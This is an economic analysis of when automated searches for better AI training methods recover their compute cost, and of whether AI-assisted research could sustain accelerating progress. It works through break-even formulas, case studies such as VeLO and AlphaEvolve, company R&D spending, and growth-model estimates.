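Suppose a search uses an amount K of compute and finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of m. Let D be the compute that later training would have taken with the old method. The new method takes D/m, so the search pays if

K < D × (1 − 1/m).

Solving for D gives the break-even budget, the amount of later training at which the savings exactly cover the search:

D = K × m/(m − 1).

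| Gain (m) | Share of later compute saved | Break-even budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01× | 1.0% | 101 times the search |
| 1.1× | 9.1% | 11 times the search |
| 1.4× | 28.6% | 3.5 times the search |
| 2× | 50% | 2 times the search |
| 10× | 90% | 1.1 times the search |

The same rule applies to choosing between a search and a longer training run. A developer with a fixed budget B can put all of it into one run, or spend K on a search and train with the remaining B − K. The search makes training m times as compute-efficient, so the run is equivalent to spending m × (B − K) with the old method. This exceeds B if K < B × (1 − 1/m), which is the first rule with B in place of D. Searching is better than plain scaling only above the break-even budget, so the two readings of the bitter lesson can each be right about the same search at different budgets.

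A gain of 1.1× saves 9.1% of the final training run's compute. If each trial uses a thousandth of that run's compute, the outer loop can run at most about 90 trials before it uses more compute than it saves. If ten final runs use the result, the limit is about 900. Full-size trials always use more compute than they save on a single final run, because one trial uses as much as the whole run and the gain can save only part of it. A developer could instead skip the final run and release the best trial, but with two full-size trials, the best one would have to beat a single run with twice the compute, which takes a gain of 2×.

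The same amount of compute allows far more trials with smaller models. According to Lourie and colleagues, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. A 1.1× gain in compute efficiency on a single billion-parameter run therefore saves enough for five trials with 134 million parameters, 93 with 34 million or nearly 6,000 with 4 million. Fitting an accurate scaling law with small models takes about 256 configurations, so 93 trials are too few to tune even one design properly. With 4 million parameters, the saving is enough to tune 23 designs thoroughly, but the best one then has to keep its advantage in a model 250 times larger.

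### The chance that the gain fails at full scale

If the gain holds in the final run with probability p, and otherwise the new method makes the run take a fraction f more compute, the search pays on average if

K < D × [p(1 − 1/m) − (1 − p)f].

With a 1.1× gain, a 70% chance of success and harmless failures, the number of trials the search can run before it uses more compute than it saves on average falls from 90 to 63. If failure makes the run take 5% more compute, the number falls to 48. With that penalty and a chance of success below 35%, the developer would do better to ignore the search's result, even if the search took no compute.

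Gains can also shrink without disappearing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that the speedup from optimizers such as Muon fell from 1.4× on small models to 1.1× at full size. A developer who used 20% of the final run's compute to find a 1.4× speedup, but got only 1.1× at full size, would save 9% of that run's compute, less than half of what the search used. The study compared 11 optimizers and found that most of the speedups claimed in earlier papers vanished once every optimizer was tuned fairly.

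A poorly tuned baseline can make a search look better than it is. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can shift a measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3×, which is two to three times the benefit in the 1.1× example. A search that reports a 1.3× speedup over a poorly tuned baseline may therefore have found no improvement.

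Checking the winner at larger sizes also takes compute. Training both it and the standard design at a hundredth, a thirtieth and a tenth of the final size uses about 2.2% of the final run's compute, which leaves enough for 68 trials instead of 90. The check is worthwhile if it prevents even one failure in a very large run.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The break-even rule gives the most compute a search can use, but a developer wants to know the best amount, which depends on how much the candidates vary. Suppose the logarithms of their gains are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, so a typical candidate is about 5% better or worse than the current method. Suppose also that the trials rank the candidates without error.

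If E(N) is the expected best of N candidates in standard deviations, and each trial uses a fraction c of the total budget, the net gain in logarithms is

0.05 × E(N) + ln(1 − cN).

The first term rises ever more slowly with N, while the second subtracts the training compute that the search used up. With trials at a thousandth of the budget, the results are:

| Trials | Gain of the best candidate | Budget left for training | Net gain |
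|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 99.5% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 98% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 13.4% | 90% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 14.7% | 80% | −8.2% |

The best number of trials is about 20. If each trial takes a hundredth of the compute, the best number rises to about 1,400 and the net gain to 16.5%. The search uses a small share of the compute budget in both cases, 2% with the larger trials and 1.4% with the smaller ones. Setting the derivative of the net gain to zero gives a best share of roughly 0.05/√(2 ln N), where N is the number of trials, so the share barely depends on the compute per trial. Smaller trials improve the result because the same amount of compute can run more of them.

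Trials rank candidates imperfectly, and those that use less compute usually rank them worse. Even if their scores had a correlation of only 0.7 with the true gains, trials that used a hundredth of the compute would still yield about 11%, compared with 7.6% from perfect trials at full compute. The smaller trials stop being the better choice when the correlation falls to about 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this trade-off. They gave an automated search 20 GPU-hours to find the smallest language model with an error below 2.0 bits per byte, and divided the time in four ways:

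| Training time per candidate | Candidates | Parameters of the winner | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 123,272 | 1.99 |
| 40 minutes | 30 | 3.2 million | 1.20 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11.5 million | 1.06 |
| 100 minutes | 12 | 7.9 million | 1.15 |

The search with 60 short trials found a model 26 times smaller than any of the others. But its error was barely within the limit, while the longer trials produced larger and much more accurate models. Chen and colleagues warn that the experiment does not identify the best division, because training length, the number of candidates and the quality of the result all changed together. The experiment also used a single random seed.

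To predict performance at full size, a developer also has to divide the budget among several model sizes. Lourie and colleagues derive a formula for this. It assigns many runs to the smallest models, where runs take little compute, and few to the largest. It also allows more error at sizes near the middle of the range, where an error changes the slope of the fitted scaling law least. They have not yet tested the formula experimentally.

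### Repeated rounds and reuse

A search with several rounds, each starting from the last winner, can justify using much more compute than a single round. Suppose each round has 20 trials, each trial uses a thousandth of the budget, and the spread of possible gains shrinks by a fifth after every round. The seventh round is the last whose gain outweighs the compute it uses. By then the search has run 140 trials, using 14% of the budget, for a net gain of 24%. Running the same 140 trials in a single round would leave the developer about 2% worse off than not searching.

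If gains never shrank, the best policy would be to search for 39 rounds, using 78% of the budget. The final run would then match a run with 8.4 times the total budget. In any real search, gains shrink and improvements overlap. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, overlap removed a third of the expected progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Reusing a result across training runs reduces the compute for each trial relative to the training that benefits. In the one-round example, if ten equal runs share the result, the best number of trials rises from 20 to about 170 and the net gain rises from 7.6% to 12.5%. D includes every later run that uses the method, but it stops growing once a better one replaces it.

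### VeLO and AlphaEvolve

VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, or 2.9 million TPU-hours. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI uses as the general price of an H100, that would have cost $5.8 million, though VeLO's older chips may have been cheaper.

If VeLO made training four times faster, as it did on about half of its original test tasks when measured in training steps, it would recover the cost of its meta-training after $7.8 million of later training. At a 1.1× speedup, the break-even budget is $64 million. Neither budget is large for a frontier laboratory. But VeLO's clearest successes were on tasks that one chip finishes in under an hour. A fourfold speedup saves at most $1.50 on each, so recovering the cost would take at least 3.9 million such runs.

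VeLO breaks even sooner if it also replaces tuning. Metz and colleagues tried 15 learning rates per task for the hand-designed optimizers. At up to $2 a run, someone who would otherwise do the same could save nearly $30 per task and would break even after about 200,000 tasks. Someone who would otherwise run 1,000 trials per task, as Metz and colleagues did for their most heavily tuned baseline, would break even after roughly 2,900. These figures ignore the extra time VeLO takes per step.

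Metz and colleagues recognized that the compute for meta-training had to be spread over many tasks, because meta-training on a single task would produce an excellent optimizer for it but take too much compute for most applications. They also lowered the compute per trial by sampling quick tasks more often than slow ones. Because the compute has to be spread out, transfer to new tasks is what Rezk and colleagues call a key justification for meta-training. Where VeLO doesn't speed up training, no budget is large enough to recover the compute spent on meta-training.

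A company that spends $500 million on final training would save $45 million with a reliable 1.1× gain, nearly eight times what VeLO cost, so the price of meta-training was never the main obstacle at the frontier. VeLO didn't pay for itself there because it fell behind on large models. Its successor Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train, or about $9 excluding the failed versions that came before it, and would recover that after $99 of training at a 1.1× gain. Whether Celo2 is worth using therefore depends almost entirely on whether its advantage lasts.

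AlphaEvolve is the opposite case, with a small gain applied to a very large amount of compute. Its faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the search paid for itself if it cost less than 1% of the training that used the kernel. Google DeepMind has not published the search's cost, but *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a similar system in which one trial takes about 90 seconds, including 30 seconds for the agent to reason and edit the code. At that speed, 5,000 candidates would take 125 hours on one chip, or $250. Even if the language model added $10 per candidate, the search would cost about $50,000 and break even at $5 million of training.

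The kernel's gain was also likely to hold at full scale, because AlphaEvolve could test it there. Google DeepMind ran the search on half of the matrix shapes that came up in practice and tested the winner on the other half. The result was a general rule for dividing up the multiplication, so engineers did not have to repeat the search for every new shape. AlphaEvolve scored candidates for Google's new scheduling rule in a simulator rather than in a data centre, and measurements after the rule went into use confirmed the predicted saving.

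### Three budgets

Suppose a university group plans to spend $10,000 on training its final model. For a company that spends $100 million a year on research and development compute, the comparable figure might be $15 million, and for a frontier laboratory $500 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 1.1× gain is worth the following to each:

| | Final training | Saving from a 1.1× gain | 100-GPU-hour trials this pays for |
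|---|---|---|---|
| University group | $10,000 | $909 | 4 |
| Company | $15 million | $1.4 million | 6,800 |
| Frontier laboratory | $500 million | $45 million | 227,000 |

If every trial had to use a thousandth of the final run's compute, all three could run the same 90 trials. Larger budgets help because some of the compute and money an outer loop needs does not grow with the final model. Meta-training an optimizer takes the same compute whoever uses it, and so does a trial on a model of a given size. Language model fees don't grow with the final model either. One research attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 on the TasteVal problems cost $282 on average. That is negligible for the frontier laboratory, but the university group would need a gain of about 3% to recover it.

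The university group should therefore mostly use methods that others have published. It has enough compute to tune a few settings on very small models, or to run a learned optimizer that someone else meta-trained. A more ambitious search can still be worthwhile for the field, because a published improvement saves compute for everyone who adopts it, but the group receives almost none of that saving.

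The company can pay for thousands of small trials, but it could also copy ideas from the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how these ideas spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. A search is worthwhile for the company only if it costs less than copying, or finds something the company could not copy in time. To copy, the company has to work out which ideas work and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the leaders move ahead.

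For a frontier laboratory, even very small gains pay for a large search. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's compute, and the same gain at OpenAI would be worth about $350 million a year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. If only a tenth of this went into final runs, a 1.1× efficiency gain would save $37 million. Designs such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute, are worth more to these companies than to smaller ones. The risk of failure is a harder problem for them, because one broken run at this scale could cost more than thousands of trials.

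Scaling and automated search therefore complement each other to some extent. As training budgets grow, outer loops that use a fixed amount of compute become worthwhile, as Clune expected. This benefit disappears if trials must grow as fast as the final model to stay reliable.

### What AI companies spend

In practice, developers put most of their research and development compute into something other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on such compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

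| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, come from their IPO filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final training by dividing the number of operations used to train each released model by the speed its chips probably achieved, then multiplying by $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The OpenAI total is less certain because it comes from leaked investor documents that included projections for the end of 2024. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, and falls to about 12% if the estimate excludes the cost of training the company's video models.

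These shares measure money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Shares of chip time are similar, however. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million hours, compared with about half in their study of earlier models. The share was 68.5% for the initial training on general text and above 91% for each later stage, such as reinforcement learning. They attribute the increase from the earlier models to the number of stages, each with its own settings and data to test.

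The remainder includes spending on synthetic training data, basic research, models that a company never releases, failed jobs, and idle chips, so not all of it is search. Generating data for Olmo 3 took another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the 82.2% leaves out.

The best breakdown of how developers use this compute is for Moshi, a spoken conversation model from the French laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 3,534 training runs. Design and tuning took 71% of the compute, while final training took less than 4%. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and safety analyses and ablations took the other 11%. Most runs were small, and 13% of all runs used nearly 89% of the compute.

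The break-even rule gives the gain needed to justify such budgets. If F is the amount spent on final training with the improved method, D equals mF, and the rule becomes K < F(m − 1). The gain m must then exceed (K + F)/F, the total budget divided by the amount spent on final training. This ratio is 10.4× for OpenAI in 2024, 8.1× for Z.ai, 5.6× for Olmo 3 and 4.4× for MiniMax. In the Moshi project, López-Rauhut and colleagues report a ratio of about 6.5 for the fairly standard language model inside Moshi and about 40 for the new speech model itself.

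The usual estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year across the whole field. If that is right, no company gets a tenfold gain from a year of its own research. The spending can still make sense if the gains last. With a threefold gain, OpenAI's 2024 research budget would break even after about five years of final runs of the same size, or in the third year if spending on final runs tripled annually. A share of 80% or 90% is far above the 2% that a single round of search justifies, and closer to the 78% in the example where every round built on the last without loss.

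Part of the spending goes to things that a compute-equivalent gain cannot measure. Moshi was arguably the first model to go directly from speech to speech, and a longer training run of an older system would not have produced it. Other experiments reduce the cost of serving users or make a model safer. The companies may also be spending too much on experiments, so their budgets are evidence only of the return they expect from research. Denain and Wu note that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy. MiniMax's share fits this and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

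### How much successful innovations cost

Successful improvements often needed little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 GPUs.

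The Transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. The chips in Denain and Wu's calculation, running at a quarter of their top speed, would take 45 GPU-hours to do the same work, which would cost roughly $90 at $2 an hour. FlashAttention took about 15 times as much compute. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they made a calculation more efficient without changing its result and so needed no full training runs. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, ran on hardware with about 600 times the capacity of the Transformer's machine.

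Almost any gain would justify a cost of $90 when training costs $500 million, but the catalogue leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work on which each paper built, and most of the later tests that showed an innovation still worked at scale. If a thousand ideas of similar cost had failed for every Transformer, the search would have cost about $90,000, which is trivial for a frontier laboratory but nine times the university group's training budget. Barnett did not estimate the gain from each innovation, so the return on the compute cannot be calculated from the catalogue. The catalogue also omits the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and all work on later stages of training, where Olmo 3's developers did proportionally the most experimentation.

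Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled each year. Barnett thinks compute use grew at least partly because researchers had more hardware available, in which case they may not have needed all of it.

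If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2 million at the same prices. Barnett estimates that this is between a hundredth and a tenth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A gain of between 1.01× and 1.11× would therefore save that much compute in a single run of 2025 size, enough to break even if the developer did not also use too much compute on failed attempts.

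## Would loops that pay speed up AI progress as a whole?

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel probably saved far more compute than it took to find, but a 1% saving barely speeds up the next discovery. If Google used that saving to run 1,010 trials in its next search instead of 1,000, the best candidate would be about 0.003 standard deviations better on average. For progress as a whole to keep accelerating, each improvement must save at least as much compute as it took to find and bring the next one sooner, even though researchers have already found the easiest ones.

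Some gains also have a limit. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the compute, and AI agents can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55%, a gain of 1.8×, and further work on it can never raise the gain above 2×. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a temporary burst of progress like this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as with kernels, and some of those areas have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already runs at half of a chip's top speed can become at most twice as fast.

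### A model of research progress

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the speed of progress depends on how much effort researchers put in and how much they have already discovered. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, which doubles when training to a given performance takes half as much compute. K is research compute, L is the amount of thinking that people or AI systems do, and F combines the two into a measure of research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, meaning each doubling of efficiency takes more effort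 than the last. θ is a constant.

If φ is 0 and λ is 1, constant effort adds the same amount to A every year. Efficiency then goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, so the yearly gains shrink from 2× to 1.5× to 1.33×. Doubling efficiency every year would require doubling the effort every year. Cunningham and colleagues report the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

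AI could change this by adding a feedback loop. Once AI systems do the thinking, a better algorithm lets the same chips run more of them, so L rises along with A. If research required only thinking, the speed of progress would be proportional to A^(φ+λ). With an exponent of 1.5, each doubling would take 71% as long as the one before, and in theory an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 3.4 times the length of the first. Cunningham and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" this way, as capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. With an exponent of 0.5, each doubling would take 41% longer than the one before, even if every round of research saved as much compute as it used. Whitfill and Wu consider an exponent above 1 possible, but describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed.

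### Can thinking replace compute?

Research also needs compute for experiments, so the feedback loop depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of chip time. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, and about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, the ratio won't change, just as a taxi company needs one driver for each car however much drivers earn. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

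If thinking and compute are complements, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the speed of research, however much thinking goes into it. The following figures come from the standard formula for F and give both inputs equal weight at the start:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 100× the thinking | With 1,000× | With 100,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
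| 0.71 | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 6.0× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 7.7× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 10× | 32× | 316× | none |

Small differences in elasticity have little effect at first but a very large one later. At some of these values, research would still speed up a great deal before effort neared the ceiling. But if ideas kept getting harder to find, the speed-up could not last on fixed compute, because effort would stop growing near the ceiling.

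### Four laboratories and two estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, using 27 observations that each covered one laboratory in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity was 2.58, which would make thinking and compute strong substitutes.

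The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training run, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make thinking and experiments near-perfect complements, so adding researchers would achieve almost nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

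Better algorithms do not provide those extra experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of research compute, its final training run also takes 1,000, and a near-frontier experiment takes 1% of a final run, or 10 units. The laboratory can run 100 such experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train twice as many models of the old quality, but its final run also becomes twice as powerful. An experiment at 1% of the new final run still takes 10 units, so the laboratory can run only 100 of them.

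The data cannot settle which version is right. The substitutes result held up in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1. The near-zero result has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every laboratory in every year, although that number is supposed to be one of the inputs. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the fit looks nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.98.

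The assumption of a third is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's spending breakdown, in which final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the rest was about nine times the compute for final runs. The two sources may separate research from training differently. A constant error would not affect the elasticity, because the regression uses logarithms and absorbs any fixed multiplier. A changing ratio would affect it, and the ratio seems to change, since development took a much larger share of compute for Olmo 3 than for earlier models. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

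### The case that compute limits bind late

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that a shortage of compute probably would not stop a feedback loop until its late stages. Sceptics often rely on estimates from other industries of the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment. The estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit AI research to roughly six times its current speed. Davidson thinks such estimates are a poor guide because they come from cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, while automated AI research might change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to be higher when economists allow firms more time to reorganize, and fast AI researchers might reorganize in days or weeks.

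His more important reason is that the manufacturing figures measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small models. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experimental compute of the best human expert, which supports the argument for small problems.

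Davidson also disputes the argument that near-frontier experiments limit algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the supply can support has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the main limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but a weaker limit is still possible. During the same ten years, researchers learned to use scaling laws to draw conclusions from smaller experiments, and they may not be able to repeat that improvement indefinitely. In Lourie and colleagues' tests, the laws predicted well over only about one order of magnitude, but an experiment at 1% of the frontier is two orders below it. Training compute also grew rapidly over this period, and if Gundlach and colleagues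 are right, much of the measured algorithmic progress depended on that growth.

Davidson's best guess for the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. He reached it partly by asking what unlimited superhuman researchers could do with today's chips, and he finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible. That judgement is informed by conversations with AI researchers, not measurements. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%. An explosion here means that better software alone increases effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

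### When compute is most of the effort

Fixed compute can stop the feedback loop even at an elasticity of 1, where research effort has no ceiling. A firm that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of developing a model. If thinking has the same one-third weight in research effort, ten times as much thinking multiplies that effort by only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2.

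This divides the return to research by three. The return is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, or λ/(1 − φ) in the growth equation. If research needed only thinking, a return above 1 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If thinking is a third of the effort and compute is fixed, the return has to be above 3. Cunningham and colleagues' central value is 1, so the adjusted figure is about 0.33. Even a return of 2 would give only 0.67.

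However, cost shares describe today's research, and laboratories chose its methods when research labour was scarce and expensive. If labour became abundant, they might choose methods that need fewer experiments, as Davidson expects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the trade-off directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. They note that this would be expensive, but less so with AI labour in place of people.

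### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how useful AI has to become for the feedback loop to sustain itself. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that AI systems alone are enough to make progress speed up, with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies the strength of each step around the loop:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities) > 1.

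If the product is below 1, each trip around the loop gives a smaller boost than the one before, and the acceleration dies out.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, laboratory staff and the supply of AI chips have each grown roughly threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. Past models gained about 6.5 points for every e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in training compute, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

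They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers have since reported a fourfold boost from using Claude. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same period, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

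The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also describes engineers' own work, whereas much of research is running experiments. If thinking is a third of research effort, a fourfold boost to thinking multiplies research productivity by 1.6, or only 3% per point. But the 9% gain per point is an average, and later points have probably added more than earlier ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four points added 19%, which is above the threshold.

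The threshold itself is no more certain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and each implies a different threshold if research effort grows threefold a year:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (their central value) | 1.0 | 15% |
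| 3.5× (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (a newer estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improved 10× a year and the 9% estimate were right, the loop would already be self-sustaining. But recent growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 22%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger, and that their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

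### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best direct evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

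The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main reasons for METR's conclusions. A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration could sustain itself, since testing that would require Anthropic's staff and compute to stop growing.

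An earlier METR experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, did find strongly diminishing returns when AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% improvement by human contributors costs about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The two findings are compatible if agents can speed up people's research but can't sustain it alone. Newer models may also have overcome some of this difficulty.

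Much of the evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may improve quickly at such tasks, including optimizing algorithms, and more slowly at the broader work that matters to the economy. AI research would then speed up, but that speedup would be a poor guide to how soon AI could do everything else.

### Algorithms that need scale

The 15% threshold assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If C stands for a model's capabilities and T for its training compute, this means C = A × T. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute suggests otherwise. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper explores the extreme alternative,

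C = min(A, T) × T,

in which an algorithm helps only as far as there is enough compute to take advantage of it. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Doubling T to 200 would then raise C to 40,000, because the better algorithm at last has the compute it needs. In such a world, a laboratory with fixed compute could fill its shelves with excellent algorithms and still not get a better model.

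Cunningham and colleagues go too far in calling the evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale conclusive, since Gundlach and colleagues trained only very small models. The appendix also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and had no reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Future progress would then depend less on compute than past progress suggests, which is more favourable to the feedback loop.

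### Three paths for compute

The growth model can show how much depends on the supply of compute. Suppose AI takes over the thinking in AI research and immediately supplies 100 times as much of it as the staff did. Suppose also that thinking is a third of research effort, that the elasticity of substitution is 1, and that φ is 0 and λ is 1, so the return to research is 1. Before the change, algorithms improve threefold a year. Afterwards the model gives:

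| | Algorithmic gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth of final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as now | 19× | 6.8× | 5.6× | 4–5× a year |
| All compute stays fixed | 9.2× | 2.4× | 1.7× | none |
| Only research compute grows | 19× | 6.8× | 5.6× | none |

The growing cases assume that compute for experiments and for running AI researchers triples every year. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, especially the 100-fold jump, but the differences between the rows would remain under many other assumptions.

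If compute keeps growing as it does now, automation causes a large burst of progress, after which the rate settles permanently at about 5.2× a year, up from threefold before. Larger training runs multiply the benefit and suit algorithms that need scale. To keep compute growing, AI companies must keep finding money, electricity and sites for data centres. Better models help by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this second feedback loop to work more slowly than the one through algorithms. Local opposition hinders growth, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

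With compute fixed, the burst of progress fades. By the end of the fourth year, algorithms are 56 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 81 times if the old threefold rate had continued. A ninefold gain in one year would still be a dramatic change, even if progress later slowed. Progress would slow sooner if thinking and compute were complements, and later or never if AI researchers learned to work with far fewer experiments.

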